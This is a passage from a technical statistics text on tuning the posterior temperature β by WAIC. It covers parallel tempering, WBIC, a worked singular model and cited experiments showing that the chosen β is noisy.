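For step 2, a sampler can run all the temperatures together. In parallel tempering, or exchange Monte Carlo, one Markov chain runs at each β, and the algorithm regularly proposes that two neighbouring chains swap their current parameters. If the chains at $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are at $w_1$ and $w_2$, it accepts the swap with probability

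$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big[(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\big(nL_n(w_1)-nL_n(w_2)\big)\big]\Big\}.$$

The prior cancels because it is the same at every temperature. Warm chains move easily between separate regions of good fit, and swaps let the cold chains reach those regions too, when they would otherwise stay where they started. The draws at each β are then a sample from that tempered posterior, so one run gives the whole WAIC curve.

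Swaps between neighbouring temperatures succeed often if their difference in β, multiplied by the standard deviation of the total log likelihood, is about 1 or less. When ν changes slowly with β, this standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt\lambda/\beta$, so neighbouring values of β should differ by a factor of about $1+1/\sqrt\lambda$. For λ = 17, the value for the largest reduced rank regression in Watanabe's test, covering the range from β = 0.1 to β = 10 takes just over twenty temperatures.

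Draws from the posterior at $\beta_1$ can be reused for a nearby $\beta_2$, without sampling again, by weighting each draw by $\exp[-(\beta_2-\beta_1)nL_n(w)]$. Watanabe does this in the 2012 paper to move from $1/\log n$ to $1.5/\log n$. With larger steps, a few draws carry most of the weight, which is also the problem with importance sampling for cross-validation.

### Cost and sampling checks

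With $K$ temperatures, the procedure takes about $K$ times as much computation as an ordinary Bayesian analysis, while exact cross-validation would take about $Kn$ times as much. Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, give run times for a related task, estimating the free energy of a logistic regression on 532 people. A method that samples at a ladder of temperatures took about 11 times as long as one that uses a single temperature.

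Temperature ladders built for that purpose suit WAIC poorly. For example, Friel and colleagues used temperatures $(j/40)^5$ for $j$ up to 40 for a normal mixture, so half were below about 0.03 and none was above 1.

Bad sampling affects WAIC directly because WAIC's correction is a variance. A chain that misses a region where the model predicts differently will usually underestimate $V$ and so make WAIC too low. Missing a mirror image of a sampled region, such as the same mixture with its labels swapped, does not affect the estimate because the predictions are the same. In the tanh experiment, Watanabe ran the sampler from ten different starting points for each dataset to reduce the effect of local minima, and pooled 2,000 draws.

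The theory gives two checks on the sampling, besides the usual comparison of independent chains. The Gibbs training loss cannot rise with β on any dataset, so an estimate that clearly rises indicates a sampling failure. Importance-sampling cross-validation and the two forms of WAIC should also nearly agree. Watanabe warns that they may disagree if the draws represent the posterior poorly, but they can also disagree because the dataset is too small for the expansion to be accurate at that temperature.

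### Who has tuned β this way

Published examples of choosing β by minimising WAIC appear to be rare. The closest is Carmona and Nicholls (2022), who applied stochastic gradient descent to WAIC to set hyperparameters of this kind when there are many of them, according to the review of the field in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025). Lee and colleagues instead score each value on held-out data, and in low dimensions they sample the posterior at a lattice of values, much as in the procedure above.

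Other researchers have tuned β with different criteria. The 2024 paper *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* compares simulated data with real data instead of estimating a loss. It found that the best β for a model of the senses of ancient Greek words was 0.6, and that the model's senses had collapsed at 0.3.

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, come closest to testing Watanabe's idea, because they minimised the leave-one-out log loss over a grid. They simulated 1,000 linear regression datasets at each of three sizes (100, 1,000 and 5,000 observations) and fitted a model with two inputs and a known noise variance of 1.

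In one setting the model omitted a third input with a coefficient of 1, so the true variance around the best fit was 2. The chosen β shrank roughly like $1/n$, as the formula for regular misspecified models suggests. When the model was correct, the search returned β = ∞ with a probability that did not vanish as $n$ grew, and otherwise returned values that tended to zero. In the same simulations, the β values chosen by cross-validation with squared error and by SafeBayes both settled near a constant.

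WAIC should behave like the leave-one-out loss at moderate temperatures, but its guarantees hold for fixed β and do not cover either of these extremes. WAIC may also vary little between them. McLatchie and colleagues, in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024), find that predictions become indistinguishable from those of maximum likelihood once β exceeds a threshold that appears to scale as $n^{-1/2}$. With 5,000 observations, $n^{-1/2}$ is about 0.014, so in a model where the posterior concentrates, WAIC could be nearly flat over a grid of β from 0.1 to 10.

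### Watanabe's reduced rank test

The reduced rank experiment in Watanabe's 2007 preprint also tested whether WAIC tracks the generalisation error across models. The table gives averages over the 25 training sets for each fitted rank, with standard deviations in brackets. The true rank is 3.

| Rank | λ/n | Bayes generalisation error | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 6.215 (0.034) | 6.214 (0.230) |
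| 2 | – | 3.013 (0.118) | 2.994 (0.226) |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.0284 (0.0074) | 0.0251 (0.0069) |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0308 (0.0077) | 0.0272 (0.0082) |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.0330 (0.0084) | 0.0302 (0.0087) |
| 6 | 0.034 | 0.0350 (0.0088) | 0.0314 (0.0098) |

The WAIC column must be on the error scale, although the preprint does not say so. With six outputs and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the true density's loss is about −5.3, so the raw WAIC would be close to that value for ranks 3 to 6.

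On average, WAIC puts the ranks in the right order. For ranks 3 to 6 it is 9% to 12% below the generalisation error, but each gap is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain it. WAIC's standard deviation is about as large as the generalisation error's, and several times larger than the differences between neighbouring ranks from 3 upwards.

Every fit used β = 1, so the experiment supports WAIC as an estimate of the average loss but does not test the choice of β. Each posterior took 400,000 sampling steps after the warm-up, and a grid of twenty temperatures would have taken twenty times as many.

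### WBIC and the free energy

WBIC also uses a tempered posterior, which invites confusion with tuning. It is the posterior average of the total training loss at one prescribed temperature:

$$\text{WBIC}=\mathbb{E}_w\big[nL_n(w)\big]\quad\text{at}\quad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

WBIC estimates the free energy at β = 1, $F_n(1)$. The free energy is zero at β = 0 and its slope in β is the posterior average of $nL_n(w)$, so $F_n(1)$ is the mean of this posterior average over β from 0 to 1. The posterior average decreases as β rises, so it equals $F_n(1)$ at exactly one β. To leading order, the posterior average is $nL_0+\lambda/\beta$ and $F_n(1)$ is $nL_0+\lambda\log n$. Equating the two gives $\beta=1/\log n$, which is about 0.16 for 500 observations.

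This temperature depends only on the sample size and is chosen to evaluate an integral, not to make good predictions. The free energy also adds up the losses from predicting all $n$ observations in sequence, while the generalisation loss measures only the loss on the next one.

WBIC can work well for choosing between models. In a similar reduced rank experiment, it identified the true rank in all 100 datasets. Friel and colleagues found it less accurate as an estimate of the free energy itself, which it tended to underestimate, especially with vague priors or small samples. Underestimating the free energy overstates the evidence for a model. In a regression on 42 pieces of pine, the exact free energy was 310.1 and WBIC averaged 308.3. The inverse temperature that would have given the exact value was about 0.19, while WBIC uses $1/\log 42=0.27$.

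Minimising the free energy over β cannot replace minimising WAIC. Statisticians often choose a model's hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood, but $Z_n(\beta)$ is a marginal likelihood only at β = 1. For the single coin toss, $Z_n(\beta)$ is $1/(1+\beta)$, which is largest at β = 0, where the posterior ignores the data. $Z_n(\beta)$ is also largest at β = 0 for any other discrete data, because the log likelihood is never positive. Lee and colleagues make the related point that one cannot estimate a learning rate by giving it a prior and inferring it jointly with the parameters.

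*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* connects the two criteria:

$$n\,\mathbb{E}[\text{WAIC}(\beta)]=\mathbb{E}[\text{WBIC}]-\lambda\Big(\log n-\frac1\beta\Big)+\nu\Big(\frac1{\log n}\Big)+\nu(\beta)\Big(1-\frac1\beta\Big)+o(1).$$

The equation follows from writing both criteria as $nL_0$ plus terms in λ and ν, then eliminating $nL_0$. At β = 1 the last ν term vanishes, so the draws for WBIC are enough to approximate WAIC. This could halve the sampling for an analyst who wants both. The paper reports no numerical experiments, and its error bound for this approximation is larger than the order $1/n$ differences that must be detected when tuning β. At any other β the formula still requires $V$ at that β, so the analyst still has to sample at each temperature on the grid.

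## A small singular model worked through at every temperature

In most singular models the true generalisation error is out of reach, so nobody can lay it beside the WAIC curve and compare the two. The model in this section is simple enough to allow it. Each observation is a point in three-dimensional space,

$$x=ab+\text{noise},$$

where $a$ is a number, $b$ is a vector of three numbers, and the noise is standard normal in each coordinate. All four parameters have independent standard normal priors, and the true mean is zero. The results come from direct calculation and numerical integration, not from a published experiment.

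This is the product model $y=abx+\text{noise}$ with a vector in place of $b$ and a constant input. It is a reduced rank regression with one input, one hidden unit, three outputs and a true rank of zero. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) credits Aoyagi and Watanabe with deriving the learning coefficients for reduced rank regression, and *Learning under Singularity* (2024) tests an information criterion on this family because those coefficients are known. For the model here, the learning coefficient λ can also be derived from the prior alone.

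### The prior on the mean

Predictions depend on the parameters only through the mean $c=ab$. For a given $a$, the prior makes $c$ normal with variance $a^2$ in each coordinate, and averaging over $a$ gives the prior density of $c$. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derive the density of the outputs of any linear network with normal weights. With one hidden unit and three outputs, their formula reduces to

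$$\pi(c)=\frac{K_1(|c|)}{2\pi^2|c|},$$

where $K_1$ is a modified Bessel function. Near zero $K_1(r)$ is close to $1/r$, so the density behaves like $|c|^{-2}$. The spike arises because a value of $a$ near zero brings the whole mean close to zero, whatever $b$ is.

A thin shell of radius $|c|$ has a volume proportional to $|c|^2$, which cancels the spike exactly. The prior therefore spreads the length $|c|$ evenly near zero, and the probability of a length below a small $r$ is about $2r/\pi$. The excess loss is $|c|^2/2$, so it is below a small tolerance $t$ when $|c| < \sqrt{2t}$. The prior probability of this is proportional to $t^{1/2}$, which gives λ = 1/2. The model has four parameters but the same λ as a regular model with one, while a regular model with a free mean in three dimensions has λ = 3/2.

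The scalar product model has the same λ but a multiplicity of 2, because $a=0$ and $b=0$ contribute equally to its prior mass. In the model used here, $b=0$ imposes three conditions and $a=0$ imposes only one, so parameters near $a=0$ dominate. The multiplicity is therefore 1, and no logarithm slows the approach to the large-sample limit.

### The posterior mean

Let $y$ be $\sqrt n$ times the sample mean, which is standard normal in three dimensions when the true mean is zero. On the same scale, write $u=\sqrt n\,c$. For large $n$ the tempered posterior density of $u$ is proportional to

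$$|u|^{-2}\,e^{-\beta|u-y|^2/2}.$$

In spherical coordinates the shell volume again cancels $|u|^{-2}$. Put $x=\sqrt\beta\,|y|$ and $s=\sqrt\beta\,|u|$. Averaging $e^{\beta u\cdot y}$ over all directions of $u$ gives $\sinh(sx)/(sx)$, so the part of the normalising constant that determines the posterior mean is

$$\frac1x\int_0^\infty e^{-s^2/2}\,\frac{\sinh(sx)}{s}\,ds=\sqrt{\frac\pi2}\;\frac1x\int_0^x e^{s^2/2}\,ds .$$

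The two sides agree because both integrals are zero at $x=0$ and have the same derivative in $x$. The derivative of the logarithm of this expression gives the posterior mean of $u$. It points in the direction of $y$, and its length is

$$\frac{m(\sqrt\beta\,|y|)}{\sqrt\beta},\qquad m(x)=R(x)-\frac1x,\qquad R(x)=\frac{e^{x^2/2}}{\int_0^x e^{s^2/2}ds}.$$

For small $x$, $m(x)$ is close to $x/3$, so in the warm limit the posterior mean is $y/3$. For large $x$, it is close to $x-2/x$, so in the cold limit the posterior mean is $y$, the maximum likelihood estimate. The temperature therefore controls how far the estimate shrinks towards zero. On a typical dataset, with $|y|^2=3$, ordinary Bayes multiplies the sample mean by 0.48.

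### The errors

For a normal density with known variance, $n$ times the Bayes generalisation error is half the squared distance between the posterior mean of $u$ and the true value, to leading order. The width of the posterior drops out, as it does in a correct regular model. With a true mean of zero, the average over datasets is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[m(\sqrt\beta\,|y|)^2\big]}{2\beta}.$$

The functional variance $V$ tends to the posterior variance of $u$, summed over the three coordinates. It also has a simple form:

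$$\beta V=1+x\,m(x)-m(x)^2 .$$

Half of its average is ν(β), and subtracting 2ν from the generalisation figure gives the training figure. Watanabe proves that, for individual datasets, $n$ times the sum of the two Bayes errors, plus $V$, tends to $2\lambda/\beta$. This example satisfies that relation, and the three terms add up to exactly $1/\beta$ for every $y$.

| β | Training error × n | Generalisation error × n | ν(β) |
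|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | −0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.94 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | −1.04 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 1 | −1.19 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | −1.34 | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| 4 | −1.43 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
| → ∞ | −1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Cooling lowers the training error and raises the generalisation error at every step. From the warm limit to the cold one, the training error falls by 0.67/n and the generalisation error rises by 1.33/n, to nine times its starting value. The effective number of parameters for overfitting, 2ν, rises from one to three. As in the cubic model, this happens because the truth lies at the prior's spike and only a warm posterior stays close to it.

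For Gibbs prediction, the generalisation error times $n$ is $\lambda/\beta+\nu(\beta)$. This is 1.35 at β = 1, falls to a minimum of about 1.31 a little below β = 2, and rises to 1.50 in the cold limit. It grows without bound as β approaches zero, because a single draw from a warm posterior is usually far from the truth, even though the average over draws is close to it. So on the same data, warming the posterior from β = 1 lowers the error when predicting with averaged densities, while predicting with one draw works better if the posterior is cooled to just below β = 2.

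### How warm is the warm limit?

The first row of the table lets $n$ grow before β goes to zero, as Watanabe's proofs require. With a finite sample, a very low β makes the posterior so wide that the averaged density is noticeably wider than the true one. This adds about

$$\frac{1}{12\,\beta^2 n}$$

to $n$ times the generalisation error. For $n=10{,}000$ the extra term is 0.0008 at β = 0.1, which is negligible. At β = 0.01 it is 0.083, half as large as the limiting value of 1/6.

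So the warm limit applies when β is well below 1 but well above $1/\sqrt n$. With a true mean of zero, the best fixed β at $n=10{,}000$ is about 0.04, where $n$ times the error is 0.18. As the sample grows, the best β shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$.

### Moving the truth away from zero

A true mean of exactly zero is the most favourable case for a warm posterior. Suppose instead that the true mean is $h/\sqrt n$ for some fixed vector $h$. We cannot clearly distinguish this mean from zero, however large the sample, because it shrinks at the same rate as the sampling noise. Watanabe mentions earlier work on the learning coefficient for truths at this distance from a singularity.

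Now $y$ is normal with mean $h$. The warm limit predicts with $y/3$, so $n$ times its error is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big|\frac y3-h\Big|^2=\frac16+\frac{2|h|^2}{9}.$$

The first term is sampling noise, which shrinkage cuts to a ninth, and the second is the bias that shrinkage introduces. The cold limit has the full sampling noise but no bias, so its figure is 3/2 whatever the true mean is. The sum of the two terms equals 3/2 at $|h|^2=6$, where the true mean is about 2.4 standard errors from zero.

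| $\lvert h\rvert^2$ | Warm limit | β = 1 | β = 2 | Cold limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 3.72 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.50 |

Each entry is the generalisation error times $n$. Ordinary Bayes is close to the best entry in its row once $|h|^2$ reaches 3. Its error is lower than the warm limit's above about $|h|^2=4.5$, and lower than maximum likelihood's until about 13, after which it is slightly higher. At $|h|^2=6$, the warm limit and maximum likelihood tie, ordinary Bayes has a lower error than both, and β = 0.5 has a slightly lower error still, at 1.23.

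For large $|h|$ the posterior mean is close to

$$\Big(1-\frac{2}{\beta|y|^2}\Big)y .$$

At β = 2 this is the James–Stein estimator, a shrinkage rule that in three or more dimensions has a lower expected squared error than the sample mean, whatever the true mean. This is why β = 2 has the lowest error in the last row, though its advantage over maximum likelihood is only 0.03 and shrinks as $|h|$ grows. For any fixed nonzero true mean, $|h|$ grows with the sample size, and the error at every fixed β approaches $3/(2n)$.

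Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a similar trade-off at β = 1. They used deep ReLU networks with fixed weight scales to define priors on a normal mean, and measured squared error. In their simulations, the resulting estimate beat the sample mean when the true mean was near zero. They also proved that it does worse when the true mean is large enough, because the prior's light tails make the estimate shrink large means too much. Keeping β at 1, they put a heavy-tailed prior on the scale of the network's output, which removed the excess error at large means and kept most of the benefit near zero. So a prior that shrinks too much can be corrected without changing the temperature.

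Averaged over this example's prior, the error is still lowest at β = 1, as Aitchison's theorem requires. The prior spreads $|h|$ evenly near zero, so the average includes many true values of $h$ at which the warm limit is badly biased. The prior probability that $|h|^2$ is below 6 is about $(2/\pi)\sqrt{6/n}$, which is 5% at $n=1000$. A user who expects the mean to be near zero more often than that has information the prior omits, and warming the posterior is a rough way to include it.

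### What WAIC selects

In practice $h$ is unknown, and the choice of β has to come from $y$. To put WAIC on a common scale, subtract the training loss of the density with mean zero, which is the same at every β. Then

$$n\cdot\text{WAIC}=\frac{m(x)^2}{2\beta}-\frac{x\,m(x)}{\beta}+1+x\,m(x)-m(x)^2,\qquad x=\sqrt\beta\,|y| .$$

The first two terms are the Bayes training loss and the rest is $\beta V$. In the two limits this becomes

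$$1-\frac{5|y|^2}{18}\ \ \text{(warm)},\qquad 3-\frac{|y|^2}{2}\ \ \text{(cold)}.$$

The constants 1 and 3 are the penalties for flexibility, each equal to 2ν in its limit. The terms in $|y|^2$ measure how much each posterior improves the fit by moving the predicted mean away from zero.

WAIC is lower in the warm limit when $|y|^2$ is below 9. If the true mean is zero, $|y|^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and is below 9 in 97% of datasets. In those datasets, minimising WAIC selects the better of the two extremes.

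The comparison is also right on average for other truths. Since $\mathbb{E}|y|^2=3+|h|^2$, the expected warm value minus the expected cold value is

$$-2+\frac29\big(3+|h|^2\big)=\frac{2|h|^2}{9}-\frac43,$$

which is exactly the difference between the true errors. It changes sign at $|h|^2=6$, so choosing between the limits by WAIC amounts to an unbiased test of whether $|h|^2$ exceeds 6.

This unbiasedness holds at every temperature because of a result by Charles Stein. For an estimator of a normal mean, Stein's unbiased risk estimate adds a penalty for how strongly the estimator responds to the data. In this model that response, summed over the coordinates, is $\beta V$. WAIC therefore equals half of Stein's risk estimate plus a term that depends on the data but not on β, so the same β minimises both. Coulson and Wells use Stein's risk estimate to prove their result about large means.

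At $|h|^2=6$ the comparison is unbiased but noisy. The difference in $n\cdot\text{WAIC}$ between the limits has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.2, not much less than the errors of 1.5 that it is meant to compare. The next table shows the results of always choosing the limit with the lower WAIC.

| $\lvert h\rvert^2$ | Datasets on which the warm limit wins | Error × n after choosing | Error × n at β = 1 |
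|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 79% | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 57% | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 10% | 1.81 | 1.52 |

When the true mean is zero, choosing the inverse temperature by WAIC gives a lower average error than ordinary Bayes. WAIC chooses wrongly on 3% of datasets, and this nearly doubles the average error from the warm limit's 0.17. The increase is large because the wrong choices occur only when $|y|^2$ exceeds 9, and on those datasets the cold limit's error is at least $4.5/n$.

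At $|h|^2=6$ both limits have an average error of 1.50, but choosing between them by WAIC gives 1.86, because the choice depends on the same noise that causes the errors. If noise makes $y$ too short, minimising WAIC tends to select the warm limit, which shortens the estimate further. If noise makes $y$ too long, it tends to select the cold limit, which leaves the excess in place. A larger sample does not help, because neither the rule nor the distribution of $y$ depends on $n$.

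On most datasets, minimising WAIC over all β gives a similar result to comparing only the two extremes. When $|y|^2$ is below 7.5, as it is for 94% of datasets with a true mean of zero, WAIC is lowest in the warm limit. Above 7.5 the minimum moves to a small positive β, and just above 9 it jumps from about 0.2 to about 3. At the jump the curve has two nearly equal minima, and $n\cdot\text{WAIC}$ varies by only about 0.1 over the whole range of β, so a tiny change in the data can change the selected β by a factor of more than ten.

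## How reliable a WAIC-chosen temperature is

At any β fixed in advance, WAIC and the Bayes generalisation loss have nearly the same average over datasets. A user has only one dataset, and there the two can move in opposite directions. Watanabe proves this in the 2010 paper on cross-validation. Let $B_g$ be the Bayes generalisation error and $C_v$ the cross-validation error, which is the leave-one-out loss minus $L_n$. Then

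$$B_g+C_v=\frac{(\beta-1)V}{n}+\frac{2\lambda}{\beta n}$$

up to terms smaller than $1/n$. The proof is short. The two Bayes errors and $V/n$ add up to $2\lambda/(\beta n)$, and $C_v$ exceeds the training error by $\beta V/n$. WAIC agrees with cross-validation to this order, so WAIC minus $L_n$ can replace $C_v$ in the identity.

At β = 1 the right-hand side is $2\lambda/n$, which is the same for every dataset, so a dataset with an unusually low WAIC error has an unusually high generalisation error. This happens because the noise that moves the estimate away from the truth also improves its fit to the sample. For example, when estimating a normal mean, if the sample mean differs from the true mean by δ, the generalisation error is about $\tfrac12\delta^2$ and the WAIC error is about $1/n-\tfrac12\delta^2$.

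### The tanh experiment

Watanabe checked the identity on the tanh network, using the same 100 datasets of 200 points each as in the comparison of WAIC with cross-validation. The network has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, giving 18 parameters. Two of the hidden units were redundant, which made the model singular. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and each weight had a normal prior with standard deviation 10.

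| | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes generalisation error | 0.0264 | 0.0120 |
| Bayes training error | −0.0511 | 0.0165 |
| WAIC, on the error scale | 0.0278 | 0.0134 |
| Cross-validation error | 0.0298 | 0.0137 |
| Generalisation plus cross-validation error | 0.0562 | 0.0071 |

WAIC matched the generalisation error on average, but the two had a correlation of −0.873 across datasets. The sum in the last row varied much less than either of its parts. If the parts had been independent, the sum's standard deviation would have been 0.018.

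Multiplying the mean of that sum by $n/2$ gives 5.6, which matches Watanabe's estimate of λ. The estimate of ν(1) was 7.9. In a correct regular model with 18 parameters, λ and ν(1) would both be 9.

We can use these two numbers to predict the effect of a small change in temperature. At β = 1 the expected generalisation error has slope $(\nu(1)-\lambda)/n$, which is $2.3/200=0.0115$ per unit of β, so a slightly warmer posterior should predict better. Going from β = 1 to 0.9 should lower the error by about 0.001, or 4%. Watanabe's estimate ν′(1) ≈ 3.6 gives the curvature, $2(\lambda-\nu(1)+\nu'(1))/n$. With the curvature included, the predicted reduction from β = 1 to 0.8 is 0.002, or 8%. Watanabe did not fit the network at other temperatures, so these figures remain predictions.

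### Noise that cancels and noise that does not

Most of the noise in WAIC is common to all temperatures, so it cancels when temperatures are compared on the same data. In the normal-mean example, the term $-\tfrac12\delta^2$ is the same at every β and cancels completely. A gain of 0.001 may therefore be detectable even though WAIC itself has a standard deviation of 0.0134.

In singular models, the fluctuations in WAIC at two temperatures cancel only partly. In the three-dimensional model $x=ab+\text{noise}$ with a true mean of zero, for example, $n$ times WAIC on the error scale has a standard deviation of 0.68 in the warm limit and 1.22 in the cold limit. The difference between the two has a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.54, which would be 1.40 if they were independent.

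Differentiating Watanabe's identity at β = 1 gives a similar comparison for the tanh network. The slopes of WAIC and the generalisation error add up to $(V-2\lambda)/n$ on each dataset. If $V$ were constant, the datasets on which cooling does most harm would be those on which WAIC rises least with β. From the standard deviations and correlations Watanabe reports, $V$ has a mean of 15.8 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The sum of the slopes, multiplied by $n$, therefore has a mean of 4.6 and the same standard deviation. At least one of the slopes, also multiplied by $n$, must then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 or more, which is about half its mean of 2.3.

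Replacing $V$ with its average would not reduce the noise in WAIC, because the variation in $V$ offsets part of the noise in the training error. Watanabe notes that the training error plus the constant $2\nu/n$ is also correct on average, but in the experiment its standard deviation was 0.0165, larger than that of WAIC.

Watanabe concludes that minimising the cross-validation loss or WAIC reduces the generalisation loss on average, but does not ensure the lowest generalisation loss for the dataset in hand.

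### A theorem about priors

Watanabe (2015), in *Bayesian Cross Validation and WAIC for Predictive Prior Design*, made that conclusion precise for a related problem, choosing a hyperparameter of the prior in a regular model at β = 1. Suppose the prior changes from $\varphi_0$ to $\varphi$. Both WAIC and the cross-validation loss then change by

$$\frac{M}{n^2}+O_p(n^{-3}),$$

where $M$ is a quantity that a user can compute from the data. The average generalisation loss changes by $\mathcal M/n^2$, where $\mathcal M$ is the large-sample limit of $M$. The two differ by about $n^{-1/2}$, so the hyperparameter with the lowest WAIC converges to the one with the lowest average loss.

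The loss on the particular dataset behaves differently. Let $\hat w$ be the parameter with the highest posterior density under $\varphi_0$. The change in the loss is

$$\frac1n(\hat w-w_0)\cdot\nabla\log\frac{\varphi}{\varphi_0}(\hat w)+O_p(n^{-2}),$$

which is of order $n^{-3/2}$ and has a random sign. A new prior moves the estimate a short way in a nearly fixed direction. Whether that is towards the truth depends on the sampling error $\hat w-w_0$, which the user cannot observe. These gains and losses cancel in the average, which leaves the smaller term of order $n^{-2}$.

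Watanabe illustrated the difference by fitting a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance to 10,000 datasets of 25 points. The hyperparameter was the power of the precision (one over the variance) in the prior. Changing from a flat prior to a power of −1 lowered the generalisation loss by 0.0016 on average and WAIC by 0.0018. The standard deviation of the change was 0.0008 for WAIC but 0.0129 for the generalisation loss. The latter is eight times the average improvement, so even the right choice made predictions worse on many datasets.

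The chosen power was fairly stable. The best value was close to −1, and minimising WAIC gave −0.94 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Cross-validation averaged −0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave the most stable values, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but their average of −0.30 was far from the best value. In a linear regression with five inputs, where the best prior precision was 5, the values chosen by WAIC averaged 5.0 but had a standard deviation of 1.9.

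The theorem excludes singular models, and Watanabe leaves the extension to them as an open problem. Even in regular models, it does not cover the choice of β, because it compares priors whose ratio stays the same as $n$ grows. Changing β instead multiplies the posterior by a power of the likelihood, which becomes more extreme with every observation.

### Why more data may not settle the choice

WAIC can reliably find the best β only if the noise in WAIC differences is small compared with the true differences in average loss. The table gives the order of both for β in a fixed range, with Watanabe's case of a changing prior for comparison.

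| | True average difference | Noise in the WAIC difference |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prior, regular model | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-5/2}$ |
| Changing β, regular and misspecified | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| Changing β, regular and correct | $n^{-2}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ |
| Changing β, singular | $n^{-1}$ | $n^{-1}$ |

In a regular model, WAIC differences between temperatures depend mainly on an estimate of $d-\mathrm{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, divided by $n$. If the model is misspecified and this quantity is not zero, its sign soon becomes clear as $n$ grows, which shows whether colder or warmer posteriors predict better. If the model is correct, the quantity is zero and the WAIC differences are mostly estimation error.

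In a singular model, $n$ times the WAIC error converges to a random curve in β. Its shape depends on the limiting noise process $\xi(u)$, which stays equally random however large the sample is, so the β at its lowest point is random too. A larger sample makes a wrong choice of β less harmful, because all the errors shrink like $1/n$, but no less likely.

### The correct regular case in detail

The normal mean with a flat prior shows what happens when the model is correct. Bayes prediction at β uses a normal density centred at the sample mean with variance $1+s$, where $s=1/(\beta n)$. Let $S^2$ be the average squared distance of the observations from their mean. Up to terms that do not depend on β,

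$$\text{WAIC}=\tfrac12\log(1+s)+\frac{S^2}{2(1+s)}+\frac{s}{2n}.$$

If $S^2$ is at most $1+1/n$, this rises with $s$ throughout, so WAIC is lowest at β = ∞. Otherwise the minimum is near $s=S^2-1$, where the predictive variance roughly matches the sample variance. The selected β then shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$.

The chosen β thus depends on whether the sample happens to be more or less spread out than the model predicts. WAIC is lowest at β = ∞ in 66% of datasets at $n=20$ and 52% at $n=2000$. The exact generalisation error, averaged over datasets, is lowest at β = 1. McLatchie and colleagues also show this by differentiating the averaged error.

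At $n=20$, choosing β by minimising WAIC gives an average generalisation error of about 0.028, compared with 0.024 at β = 1. For large $n$, the error approaches $3/(4n)$, which is 50% higher than the $1/(2n)$ at β = 1. The extra $1/(4n)$ comes from the datasets on which the selected β is very small and the predictive density is too wide.

McLatchie and colleagues found similar behaviour when they chose β by cross-validation for a normal mean with a standard normal prior. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each sample size. In small samples, most selected values were either β = 0, which means predicting from the prior alone, or β = ∞. Fewer were zero as $n$ grew. McLatchie and colleagues call the optimisation ill-defined and point out that the selected value has infinite variance if there is any chance of selecting β = ∞.

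In the correct-model simulations of Ray and colleagues, about half of the selected values were β = ∞, and the rest shrank roughly like $n^{-0.63}$. With their standard normal prior, a β that shrinks at this rate biases the posterior mean of the coefficients towards zero by an amount of order $n^{-0.37}$, which eventually exceeds the sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

Ray and colleagues also analysed a survey of the wages of 28,155 American men in 1988, regressing log wage on education, ethnicity, experience and experience squared. They fitted this model, and two versions that each omitted one term, to random subsamples. Minimising the leave-one-out log loss gave β = ∞ for all three models, so the choice was stable but did not distinguish the fuller model from the poorer ones. The regular formula predicts a cold choice whenever the data are less scattered than the model assumes, which may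 explain this result.

### How much a poor choice matters

Randomness in the chosen β does little harm if all the candidate values predict equally well. Under the convergence theorem of McLatchie and colleagues, they do so as $n$ grows if nearby parameters give similar densities and the tempered posterior concentrates on a single best parameter. The model may be misspecified. The theorem also holds if β shrinks as $n$ grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than $(\log n)/n$, but convergence is then slower because the effective sample size is βn.

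They leave open whether the result extends to statistically non-identifiable models such as Bayesian neural networks, and note that those models never meet the result's assumptions. Even if it does extend, β could still matter in those models, because two errors can both tend to zero while their ratio stays the same. In the three-dimensional model, for example, predictions at every fixed β converge to the truth, but when the true mean is zero, the error at β = 4 stays about twice the error at β = 1.

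The theorem also does not make β = ∞ a safe default. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that is more likely to land heads but lands tails on all $n$ tosses. Maximum likelihood gives heads a probability of zero, and any finite β would predict better. Minimising WAIC still selects β = ∞ on such a dataset, because the training loss and WAIC's correction both tend to zero as β grows. The loss on the next head is then infinite. Because such datasets have a positive probability, the average loss after tuning over all β is infinite at every sample size.

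### The optimism of a minimum

Even when WAIC is unbiased at each β, its lowest value over many β is too low on average, because the minimum tends to fall where the noise is favourable. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, study this bias for cross-validation. If $K$ equally good candidates have independent scores with standard deviation σ, the best score beats the average by about

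$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{K-\tfrac12}{K}\Big),$$

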